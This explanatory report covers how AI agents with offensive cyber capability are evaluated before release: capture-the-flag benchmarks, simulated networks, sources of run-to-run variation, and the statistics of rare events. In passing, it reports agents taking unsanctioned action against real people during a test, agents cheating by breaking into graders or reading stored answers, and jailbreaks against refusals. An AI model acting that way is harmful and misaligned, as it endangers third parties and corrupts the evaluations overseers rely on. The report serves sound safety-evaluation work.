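# Testing AI agents with offensive cyber capability before release when their behaviour varies between runs

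## What is tested, and why runs differ

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. It writes a command, reads the result, and chooses its next command based on it. Agents that run on the strongest current models can find flaws in software, write programs that exploit those flaws, and spread from one computer to another inside a network. The same agent could help criminals or penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, so developers and government institutes test agents for offensive cyber capability before release. An agent may succeed at a task in one run (one complete attempt, from the first instruction to the end) and fail at the same task in the next. It may also do something in the fortieth run that it did in none of the previous thirty-nine. This variation, called non-determinism, limits what a tester can conclude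 from any set of results.

How much capability counts as dangerous is partly a matter of policy. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only the goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". Before releasing its next model, Astra, the company said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical.

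A tester never examines the model alone. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels: the model, which interprets and reasons; the agent, which is the model plus its memory, its tools and the program that runs the loop; and the deployed system, which also includes other agents and the people around them. A test result applies to the level at which it was obtained. The same model may score higher with better tools, or look harmless with clumsy ones.

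### One test, from task to score

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is a small benchmark that clearly shows how a typical test is designed. It consists of 40 exercises from hacking competitions, adapted for agents. The models originally tested on it are long out of date, but the design is still standard.

Each exercise is a capture-the-flag task, in which the agent must retrieve a secret piece of text, the flag, from a target system. The agent receives a short description of the goal and some starter files. In one task, the target is a website whose login page requires a one-time password. The agent gets a copy of the site's source code containing a dummy flag. The real flag is on a running server, so the agent has to find the weakness in the code and then use it against the server.

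The agent works inside a container, a sealed-off computing environment, running a version of Linux with security tools. The target server runs in its own container on the same private network. The agent uses what is in its memory to write a response that includes one command. The test software executes the command, which may change the environment, and adds the output to the agent's memory. The agent then writes its next response, and the cycle repeats. The Cybench agent's memory holds only the opening instructions and the last three exchanges, so anything older is lost unless the agent has carried it forward in its notes. The run ends when the agent submits an answer or reaches the step limit. A grading program then compares the answer with the flag and records 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues also broke their tasks into intermediate questions, so that an agent that found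 the right file but never reached the flag could earn partial credit.

Testers cap each run by steps, time, money or, most often, tokens, which are the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. They do this to limit costs, which add up over many tasks and repeats. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, puts the average run under a cap of 50 million tokens at about $10. Using the same cap for every model also makes their results easier to compare. For its long-term trend line, AISI allows each model 2.5 million tokens per task, though its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that this understates what current models can do.

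An agent that fails under a token cap may lack the ability or may just have run out of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested finished one of its simulated networks on a budget below 30 million tokens. The paper concludes more generally that if success is still rising with budget when a test stops, the score is only a lower bound.

Grading is simple when a task has a flag, because the grader only has to compare two strings. Many security tasks have no flag, so the grader needs another way to decide what counts as a success, and it can get this wrong. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent writes a faulty program to probe its target. The program crashes, and the agent reports the crash as a flaw in the target. A grader that looks only for crashes would count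 this as a success, even though the flaw is in the agent's own code. An agent that is good at breaking into systems may also find it easier to break into the grader, or to read the stored answers, than to do the task. The score is then hard to interpret as either a success or a failure, because the agent has cheated but has also shown the skill being tested.

Scores are also calculated in different ways. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, averaged over about five runs of each task. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A count like this depends on how many attempts were made at each challenge and whether one success was enough to count it as solved. The difference between an average and a count would not matter if an agent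 behaved identically every time.

### From puzzles to networks

Capture-the-flag tasks test skills one at a time. AISI keeps a suite of 95 such tasks in four tiers of difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* lists the skills they cover as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), web exploitation, cryptography, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Real intrusions combine many such skills over hours or days. To approximate them, testers build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the agent must carry out a multi-step attack.

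AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed an average of 22 steps across all ten. Liu, Dai and colleagues, a university group, have since published ranges that anybody can run. Their *AgentCyberRange* (2026) has eight networks with 156 internal machines, some of them with decoys and defensive software. The system resets each network between runs, and its grader checks a claimed success against evidence from the running machines. A score is hard to interpret without the wording of the task, because what the agent is told at the outset affects how well it does.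 On the AgentCyberRange tasks that began inside a network, GPT-5.5 solved 31.7% when it had little more than an address to start from, and 46.3% when it had concrete hints.

Models have improved quickly on these ranges. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on its hardest range to date, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no route planted by its designers. Both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. It also cautions that a set-up error had given the model a head start and that no security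 team was watching the network.

The missing security team matters a good deal. Agents are also not penalised for setting off alarms on The Last Ones, so AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the research organisation RAND, likewise calls for tests to include active defenders. A result on an undefended range shows what an agent can do to the many networks that nobody is monitoring.

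### Four questions behind the word "safe"

An official who asks whether an agent with offensive cyber capability is safe might want to know what it can do, what it tends to do when nobody has told it to misbehave, whether the safeguards around the released product hold, or whether the test itself endangers anyone. People often quote evidence on one of these questions as if it settled another.

Ranges and capture-the-flag tasks measure capability, which is what the agent can do when it tries, with good tools and enough attempts. The tester wants the highest score the agent can reach, and the work of getting there through better tools, clearer prompts and bigger budgets is called elicitation. One genuine success proves that the agent can do the task, but repeated failures may only mean that the tester gave up early.

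Propensity is how often an agent does something harmful when it has the opportunity. It can be low in a very capable agent and high in a mediocre one. AISI had explicitly directed Mythos Preview to attack the simulated network, so the result doesn't show whether the model would attack a network unasked. To test that, a tester has to give the agent an opportunity to do harm without telling it to, and count how often it does. In July 2026, agents working on a hacking exercise took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

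Safeguards are the filters, monitors and rules that a company places around a released model. They include classifiers, which are programs that detect and block requests for help with cyberattacks. Safeguards are tested separately from the model's capability. OpenAI tried a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and found that Astra refused 91.5% of them, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is also much more capable. The product may therefore have become harder to misuse while the harm from a successful misuse increased, and a single score can't measure both changes.

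Since the July incident, the risk from the test itself has been more than a technicality. AISI suspended its riskiest cyber tests and, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), resumed most of its work around the start of October with tighter controls on internet access and real-time monitoring of each run.

A release decision requires knowing both whether an agent is effective at security work and whether it is safe to deploy. Abdelnabi and colleagues observe that no existing benchmark measures both.

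The separation also explains why testers of offensive capability routinely switch the safeguards off. If an agent failed to break into the simulated network with the safeguards on, the tester could not tell from the score whether the model lacked the ability or a classifier had blocked the attempt. The score would also go out of date as soon as someone found a way past the classifier. With the safeguards off, the tester measures the capability a determined attacker would have after getting round them. AISI can do this because developers trust it with special access.

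Testing without filters has two drawbacks. The public cannot use the configuration being tested, and AISI says that its Zero Energy results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged. An unfiltered agent is also more hazardous to run in the laboratory, especially with a live internet connection, which AISI's agents had in July. AISI had granted the connection for the same reason it had removed the filters, to match what a capable human attacker could do, and it acknowledges that its own choices partly enabled what followed.

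### Why the same agent takes different routes

A language model writes one token at a time. For each position, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. This random draw, called sampling, is the most obvious reason two runs differ.

A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks lower-scoring tokens. The software divides every score by the temperature, raises the mathematical constant *e* to the power of each result, and scales the outcomes into probabilities that add up to one. If two tokens have scores that differ by exactly 1, the higher-scoring one is chosen 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5, and more than 99% at 0.2. At temperature 0 there is no draw, and the software takes the token with the highest score, so the same question should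 produce the same answer every time.

In practice it does not, and the reason was widely misunderstood until September 2025, when the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. His explanation starts with rounding. Computers keep only a fixed number of digits, so each addition may lose a little, and the amount lost depends on the order of the additions. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in the first step. If it does the subtraction first, it returns 0.1. Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

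The order changes from one request to the next because of how servers handle traffic. The usual explanation had been that the many cores of a graphics chip work in parallel and finish in no fixed sequence. He tested this by repeating one large matrix multiplication a thousand times on such a chip, and the results agreed to the last bit. To save time, a server groups many users' requests into a batch and computes them together, and the fastest way to split up the sums depends on the size of the batch. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The differences are tiny and matter only where two candidate tokens are almost tied, but a long text contains many near-ties.

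To see how large the effect was, He sent an open Chinese model, Qwen3-235B, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers began to give the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When He rewrote the relevant routines to add in the same order whatever the size of the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a benchmark job that had taken 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports building the routines into a widely used program for running models and bringing the average slowdown to about 34%.

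Testers can get repeatable output, at least when they run the model on their own machines. But fixing the randomness shows them the same path through the task each time, and they learn nothing about the other paths that users will set off with different wording on different days. Temperature 0 can also change how well the agent performs, so testers who use it may measure a weaker agent than the one people use. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports repeated runs of agents on software repair tasks. With one choice of tools, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, while another model, Devstral-2, scored about the same at 0.2 and at 0.

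Runs also vary for reasons unrelated to the model. Commands take longer in some runs than in others and may time out. Network scanners and vulnerability databases return different results from week to week, and an agent with access to the open internet may find a published solution. Less obviously, earlier runs can leave traces that affect later ones. In AISI's July test, one agent left public messages and accounts behind, and later agents found and used them. RAND saw a model benefit from progress that a different model had already made on the same target. Such runs are not separate trials, and testers who count them as separate will misjudge how much evidence they have. For this reason, Liu and colleagues reset their networks for each run.

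Small differences can grow into large ones during a run because each of the agent's responses depends on what came before. The full record of a run, called the trajectory, starts with the opening instructions and then alternates between the agent's responses and the tools' outputs. Whether a short biography says "Queens" or "New York City" hardly matters. But if an equally slight preference decides which of two machines an agent examines first, the tools will return different information, the agent will form a different plan, and after a few steps it will be working on a different problem in each run. Bjarnason and colleagues found that pairs of runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to different strategies.

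Small chances of failure at each step add up over a long attack. If an attack has 32 steps and each independently succeeds 99% of the time, the whole attack succeeds in about 72% of runs. At 97% per step, it succeeds in about 38%. Real agents can back out of a dead end and try again, so this calculation is only an illustration, but it suggests how an agent might average 22 steps on The Last Ones and finish in 3 runs out of 10. It also supports a warning from Richard and colleagues that what testers know about the variation of a single output does not carry over to a chain in which each output becomes the next input.

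A tester sees only a small sample of the trajectories an agent could produce. AISI ran its Zero Energy test on GPT-6.2 Astra 12 times. It did 122 runs, across seven models, of the exercise that went wrong in July. A harmful act that occurs once in 10,000 runs would most likely not appear in either set of runs, but would occur about a hundred times in a million. Testers therefore need to know how much they can infer from the number of runs a laboratory can carry out about a system that people will use millions of times.

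## What a number of runs can prove

Suppose an agent has the same chance, p, of succeeding at a task on every run, and no run affects another. The chance that a single run succeeds, pass@1, is then p. The chance that all k runs fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that all k succeed is pass^k = p^k. If p is 0.1, pass@5 is 0.41 and pass^5 is 0.00001. An attacker who can try five times and needs to get in once therefore has a 41% chance, while a company that needs the same agent to do the same job correctly five times in a row has a 0.001% chance.

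Testers do not know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from a record of n runs, of which c succeeded. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) uses 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. If one run in ten succeeded, 126 of the 252 ways to choose five runs leave out the success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 126/252 = 0.5. This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero, because any five of the ten runs are a fair sample of five runs. Substituting c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 0.41 for the same record, and the paper shows that this method gives too low an answer on average.

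The simpler method's errors do not average out. An agent whose true p is 0.1 has a true pass@5 of 0.41 and a 35% chance of failing all ten runs. If it fails them all, the simpler method estimates pass@5 as 0, which is 0.41 too low. If it succeeds twice, the estimate is 0.67, which is only 0.26 too high. Averaged over all possible outcomes of ten runs, the estimate is 0.35. Neither method is much use after ten failures, because the unbiased estimate is also 0 for every k up to ten and is undefined for larger k.

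Applying the formula to a whole benchmark's average success rate causes an error in the opposite direction. Suppose an agent always solves one task and never solves another. Its average success rate is 0.5, so the formula gives 1 − 0.5^5 = 0.97 for five attempts, but the agent will solve only half of the tasks however often it tries. The correct method is to calculate pass@k for each task from that task's own p and then average the results, which is how *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) defines it.

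In the software repair tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model DeepSWE-preview with one set of tools had an average success rate of 34.4%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, it would have solved 88% of them at least once in five runs and 0.5% in all five. It actually solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% in all five. Retrying helped much less than the average suggested, and the agent was much more consistent, because many tasks were either easy for it or nearly hopeless.

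Hard tasks also determine how quickly a benchmark average improves with more attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found that the chance of failure on any single task shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but that the average over a benchmark can improve far more slowly. Suppose p, the chance of solving a task in one attempt, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the tasks. After ten attempts at each task, 1 task in 11 is still unsolved on average, whereas a task with a p of 0.5 has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being unsolved. A few runs per task cannot distinguish very hard tasks from impossible ones, so anyone who extrapolates from them to a thousand runs is guessing how many of the unsolved tasks can be solved at all.

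### When nothing happens

Often the event testers are looking for, whether a successful attack or a harmful act, never occurs. If its true rate is p, the probability that all n runs are clean is (1 − p)^n. To bound p with 95% confidence, testers usually find the highest p at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing trained control programs, uses the same formula with 90% confidence and finds that about 45 clean episodes are enough to support the claim that the failure rate is below 5%.

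At 95% confidence, the bound is very close to 3/n for more than a few dozen runs, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces it to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to AI safety tests. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench test set, the bound is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

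| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance that a 1-in-1,000 behaviour never appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | practically none |

At 95% confidence, 300 clean runs support the claim that the rate of bad runs is below 1%, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean runs. If the rate were higher than the bound, a record this clean would have had about a 5% chance at most. This does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, since that would depend on what the tester believed beforehand. The bound is also not an estimate of the rate, which may be zero. If one of the 300 runs is bad, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

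The same arithmetic limits what a perfect score can show. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on AISI's hardest range, but an agent with a 78% success rate would have a 5% chance of doing the same.

If a behaviour occurs in 1 run in 1,000, a laboratory that does 100 runs will miss it about 90% of the time. At the same rate, it will occur about ten times on average in 10,000 uses after release, and the chance that it never occurs is less than 1 in 20,000.

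Kaur also asks how far a clean result should change a tester's mind. Suppose the tester thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 520 clean prompts, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to about 44%, because neither rate would have produced much harm in 520 prompts. One harmful answer among the 520 would be stronger evidence than a clean result, but would still raise the probability only to about 61%.

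How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and judges releasing an unsafe model to be a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. To tell a harm rate of 1% from half that rate, this regulator needs 915 clean prompts. For 0.1% the number is 9,204, and for 0.01% it is 92,097. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed had 2,100 prompts. Kaur concludes that such tests are worth having for common harms but are far too small for rare ones, which seems fair given these numbers.

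One harmful output, if others can reproduce it, proves that a model can produce such output. Prompts that draw no harmful output are very weak evidence that it can't, because a model that produces one very rarely would probably have given the same results.

### An older argument from aircraft and reactors

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered software that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Such software would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. Seeing a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

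The requirement was reasonable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even at a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli by a different route. If an observer with no prior opinion watches a system run for a time t₀ without failure, the chance that it will survive a further time t is t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand clean runs therefore give an even chance that the next thousand will be clean, but only about a 9% chance that the next 10,000 will be. To be much more confident after the same test, the observer must have had strong reasons for confidence before it. Littlewood and Strigini looked for such reasons and found the usual ones weak. If a development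 method has produced ten good systems out of ten, the same kind of calculation still leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh will be bad. Combining several kinds of evidence helped, but not by the orders of magnitude required.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that can be tested much faster than they are used. If a system receives only one input a month, and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, they can demonstrate the billion-to-one figure in 16 days. The exception doesn't cover a popular AI agent, because its users together start runs far faster than any laboratory does.

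However, nobody has asked for agents to meet a standard of one in a billion, and more modest claims may be affordable. At AISI's figure of about $10 for an average run, the 30,000 clean runs needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 would cost about $300,000. A bound of 1 in a million would cost about $30 million. Looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They say the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget. They add that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, so there is now more reason to doubt the test equipment, especially the part that decides whether each result was right. The same problem arises with agents. If a grader detects only half of all harmful acts, 30,000 runs without a reported one support a bound of 2 in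 10,000 rather than 1 in 10,000.

### Multiplying small numbers

Testing the parts of a system separately and multiplying their failure rates gets around the problem only if the parts fail independently. Butler and Finelli examined a case in which three teams write the same program and the computers take a vote. If each version fails once in a million times, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program, run on a million inputs, failed together much more often than independence would predict, presumably because the programmers had found the same things difficult.

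Testing cannot confirm the assumption of independence either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely reveal none, and engineers who took this as proof of independence would claim a failure rate more than 300 times too low. A developer makes the same assumption when it multiplies the share of attacks that get past a classifier by the share that get past a separate monitor to estimate the share that gets past both. Attacks that are hard for the classifier to recognise may also be hard for the monitor to recognise.

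Complete successes are rare in long attacks, so some testers split the task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared position at each one, and measure how often it reaches the next. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what follows if the agent fails every time. This depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails. Suppose an attack has four stages and every attempt at a stage has a 1% chance of success. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of finishing within 100 attempts is about one in a million. If it keeps every stage it has passed, the chance is about 1.8%.

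The same test record can therefore support very different claims, depending on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues take four milestones with ten failures at each, and require 97.5% confidence that the agent's probability of finishing the whole task is at most 1%. The record supports that claim for 169 attempts in use if failures erase all progress, but for only 10 if progress is permanent. Intruders on a real network often keep the machines they have taken over, so the second figure may be more realistic for many cyberattacks, at least where nobody is monitoring the network.

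### Forecasting what the test did not show

All of the bounds so far treat a run as a yes or a no, so a prompt that almost worked counts the same as one that was never going to work. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, tried to use the information that this discards. They start from a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model will produce the unwanted behaviour in response. A query that the model nearly always refuses may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000.

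The method depends on how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a test of 1,000 queries the tenth worst has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the worst has 10⁻². The exponent halves between the worst hundredth of queries and the worst thousandth. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will produce the behaviour 1 time in 10, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 time in 3. Evaluators could then predict that some query will routinely succeed after release, even though the model nearly always refused in the test.

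Jones and colleagues do this more carefully. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. They then fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of how rare such queries are, and extend the line to the number of queries expected in use. The method relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the line is straight.

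The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, generating 100,000 queries for each. Using between 100 and 1,000 of the queries, they forecast the highest probability that any single query among 10,000 to 90,000 others would elicit the instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the data. Low forecasts are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. The experiments also showed that small probabilities can add up, so with enough queries somebody will obtain the harmful instructions even if no single query reliably produces them.

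These results are promising, but the experiments were quite different from a test of a hacking agent. For most of the chemical and biological experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model, instead of sampling answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes this substitution. When Jones and colleagues did sample real answers, from Claude 3.5 Haiku, they needed at least 100 for each of 10,000 queries, and correctly predicted three times in four whether the worst elicitation probability would exceed 50%. It is practical to sample a million answers to short questions, but not to run an agent a million times at $10 a run. A long run also has no single harmful sentence whose probability could be calculated instead. Their experiments on power-seeking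 and similar behaviour used multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what a model would do with tools.

*Estimating Tail Risks* describes importance sampling, which needs fewer runs than sampling the model directly. The tester steers the model towards the harmful behaviour so that it appears often, then gives each result less weight according to how much the steering raised its probability. The tester can use this to estimate the risk from a given query, but not to predict which queries people will send.

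Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecast also assumes the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in use, and that the people sending them do not adapt to the model's answers. They fit the line to only ten points, so the forecast varies with the test set. Their experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while real models receive billions of queries. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but they could not check it at that scale.

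### What the numbers take for granted

These calculations all depend on the number of independent trials. Three hundred runs of one task, each starting afresh, can give a good bound for that task but very little information about any other. One run on each of 300 tasks gives a bound on the average over tasks of that kind, if the testers chose them fairly. Ten runs on each of 30 tasks are somewhere in between. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) re-ran solutions written by coding agents and found no rejections in one group, which covered 25 tasks. If the solutions are independent, the upper bound on the rejection rate is 4.95%. If only the tasks are independent, the upper bound on the share of tasks with a rejection is 11.29%.

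The usual rough correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each related group and ρ is the correlation within a group. Kaur notes that for groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. Three hundred runs would then count as about 88 independent runs. Kaur cites the report on Anthropic's Claude 2 as an example of how published figures obscure this. The report gave 4 harmful results from 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five answers to each prompt, so readers cannot tell how often an individual answer was harmful. Kaur also warns that an expert's hundred successive attempts to break a model are one trial if each attempt builds on the answer to the last.

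Runs can also share a hidden cause. Suppose that 1% of target networks contain a mistake that makes every step of an attack easy, and that the attack is impossible on the rest. A tester who measures two steps separately, on fresh networks, will find a 1% success rate for each. Multiplying these rates gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing both steps, but the true chance is 1 in 100. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a similar example to show that their guarantee fails if it relies on average success rates. It needs a limit that holds at each step whatever has happened before. In AISI's July test, some agents used what earlier agents had left behind, so their runs depended directly on earlier ones. Repeated replays from one recorded run are not independent either.

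The system must also stay the same between runs. Butler and Finelli assume a constant chance of failure, and remark that a changing one would require even more testing. Teams that use a model over the internet may not know whether it has changed. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran coding agents hundreds of times in separate containers, with fixed agent versions and model names. They still could not fix the software build, the load or the routing behind the model, so their measurements include the effects of any changes in these. An agent with a memory changes as it is used, so, as Richard and colleagues put it, it is not the same test article from one week to the next, even without an announced update.

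Deliberate improvements cause the same problem. A developer who finds a dangerous behaviour in testing will try to fix it, but the fixed model is a new one, and 300 clean runs before a change to the model or its tools can't be counted as runs of the changed system. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in the repair is to run the system for a long time again.

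The remaining assumption is that the test resembles use. For conventional software, Littlewood and Strigini required test cases to be statistically representative of the inputs in operation, and noted that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another. Kaur compared the prompts in two well-known sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real questions people had asked chatbots. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, the test prompts scored an average of about 0.18 against one another and about 0.06 against the real questions. This shows that the tests don't represent ordinary use, but not how well they represent attacks, because Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

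Even a good collection would not solve the problem, because attackers choose what they send. Imagine 10,000 ways of wording a request for help with a cyberattack, of which one always works and the rest never do. A tester who picks wordings at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success on each run, and may well do thousands of runs without a success. An attacker who finds the one that works succeeds every time, and can pass it on to others. The tester's bound is correct for the average over the tester's choices, but it doesn't limit the success rate of the worst wording. The method of Jones and colleagues addresses the worst query in a random sample, but not the worst one that a determined person could find by learning from each refusal.

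Testers can search for the worst case by having people or programs look for wordings that succeed. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that finding extreme failures shows where and how a model fails, but not how likely users are to encounter those failures. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare ever to matter, and can miss serious ones if testers look in the wrong place.

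## How much results change when a test is repeated

The simplest way to find out how much a score depends on luck is to repeat the test unchanged. Bjarnason and colleagues did this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent tries to repair a reported fault in a real open-source program and automated tests check the repair. They combined three models with two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and run the agent loop, and tested each of the six agents at two temperatures. Each of these 12 configurations attempted every task ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. Below, a "round" means one run of every task in a benchmark.

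Each configuration's best and worst rounds were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical round falls from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two rounds of the same agent will differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues point out that many papers claim improvements of this size after only one round.

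Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the standard deviation for any of the six agents, and for one it rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens about a change to Django, a toolkit for building websites, and then the wording of its plan began to differ slightly. In one run it searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. In the other it searched a whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded.

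Retrying made a large difference. At temperature 0, Devstral-2 with one of the scaffolds solved 35.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, and 24.9 percentage points more when it needed only one success in five attempts. Bjarnason and colleagues call this increase the gap between the best and worst cases in their introduction, but their results show that it is the gap between the average and best cases. The gap between the best and worst cases can be larger, and was 37.4 points for DeepSWE-preview over five attempts.

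They also calculated how many rounds a tester needs to tell two agents apart. Each agent needs about 2 × (2.8σ/Δ)² rounds, where σ is the standard deviation between rounds and Δ is the true difference between the agents. The factor of 2.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If σ is 1.5 points, detecting a difference of 2 points takes 9 rounds per agent and detecting a difference of 1 point takes 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of rounds needed. One round per agent is enough to detect a difference of 10 points.

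Averaging over 500 tasks hides much of the variation on each one. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents repeat a single task, which was to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each and scored the delivered programs on a million flights that no agent had seen. The typical pairing's scores varied more from run to run than the six pairings' average scores differed from one another. When they compared two pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead between 28% and 44% of the time. Comparing the agents reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Retraining a delivered program gave almost exactly the same score, so the scoring did not cause the variation.

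Someone who made three attempts and kept the best result that followed the rules still got a reliably better program than someone who made one attempt. An attacker similarly needs a good result rather than an accurate ranking.

### From coding tasks to hacking tasks

The models in these experiments are weaker than the strongest current ones, and repairing software is a different task from breaking into it, so the percentages should not be applied to cyber tests. The mechanism probably also applies to hacking agents, because they work through the same loop. Bjarnason and colleagues expect variation to increase as tasks get longer, but did not test this.

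Scores also vary more on a small benchmark such as Cybench, which has 40 tasks, because lucky and unlucky results cancel out less over fewer tasks. If the mix of easy and hard tasks were similar, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks would become about 5.3 points on 40. A tester would then need about 110 rounds per agent to detect a difference of 2 points, but only 5 to detect a difference of 10. The score of an agent that solves almost everything or almost nothing varies much less, because the outcome of most tasks is nearly certain.

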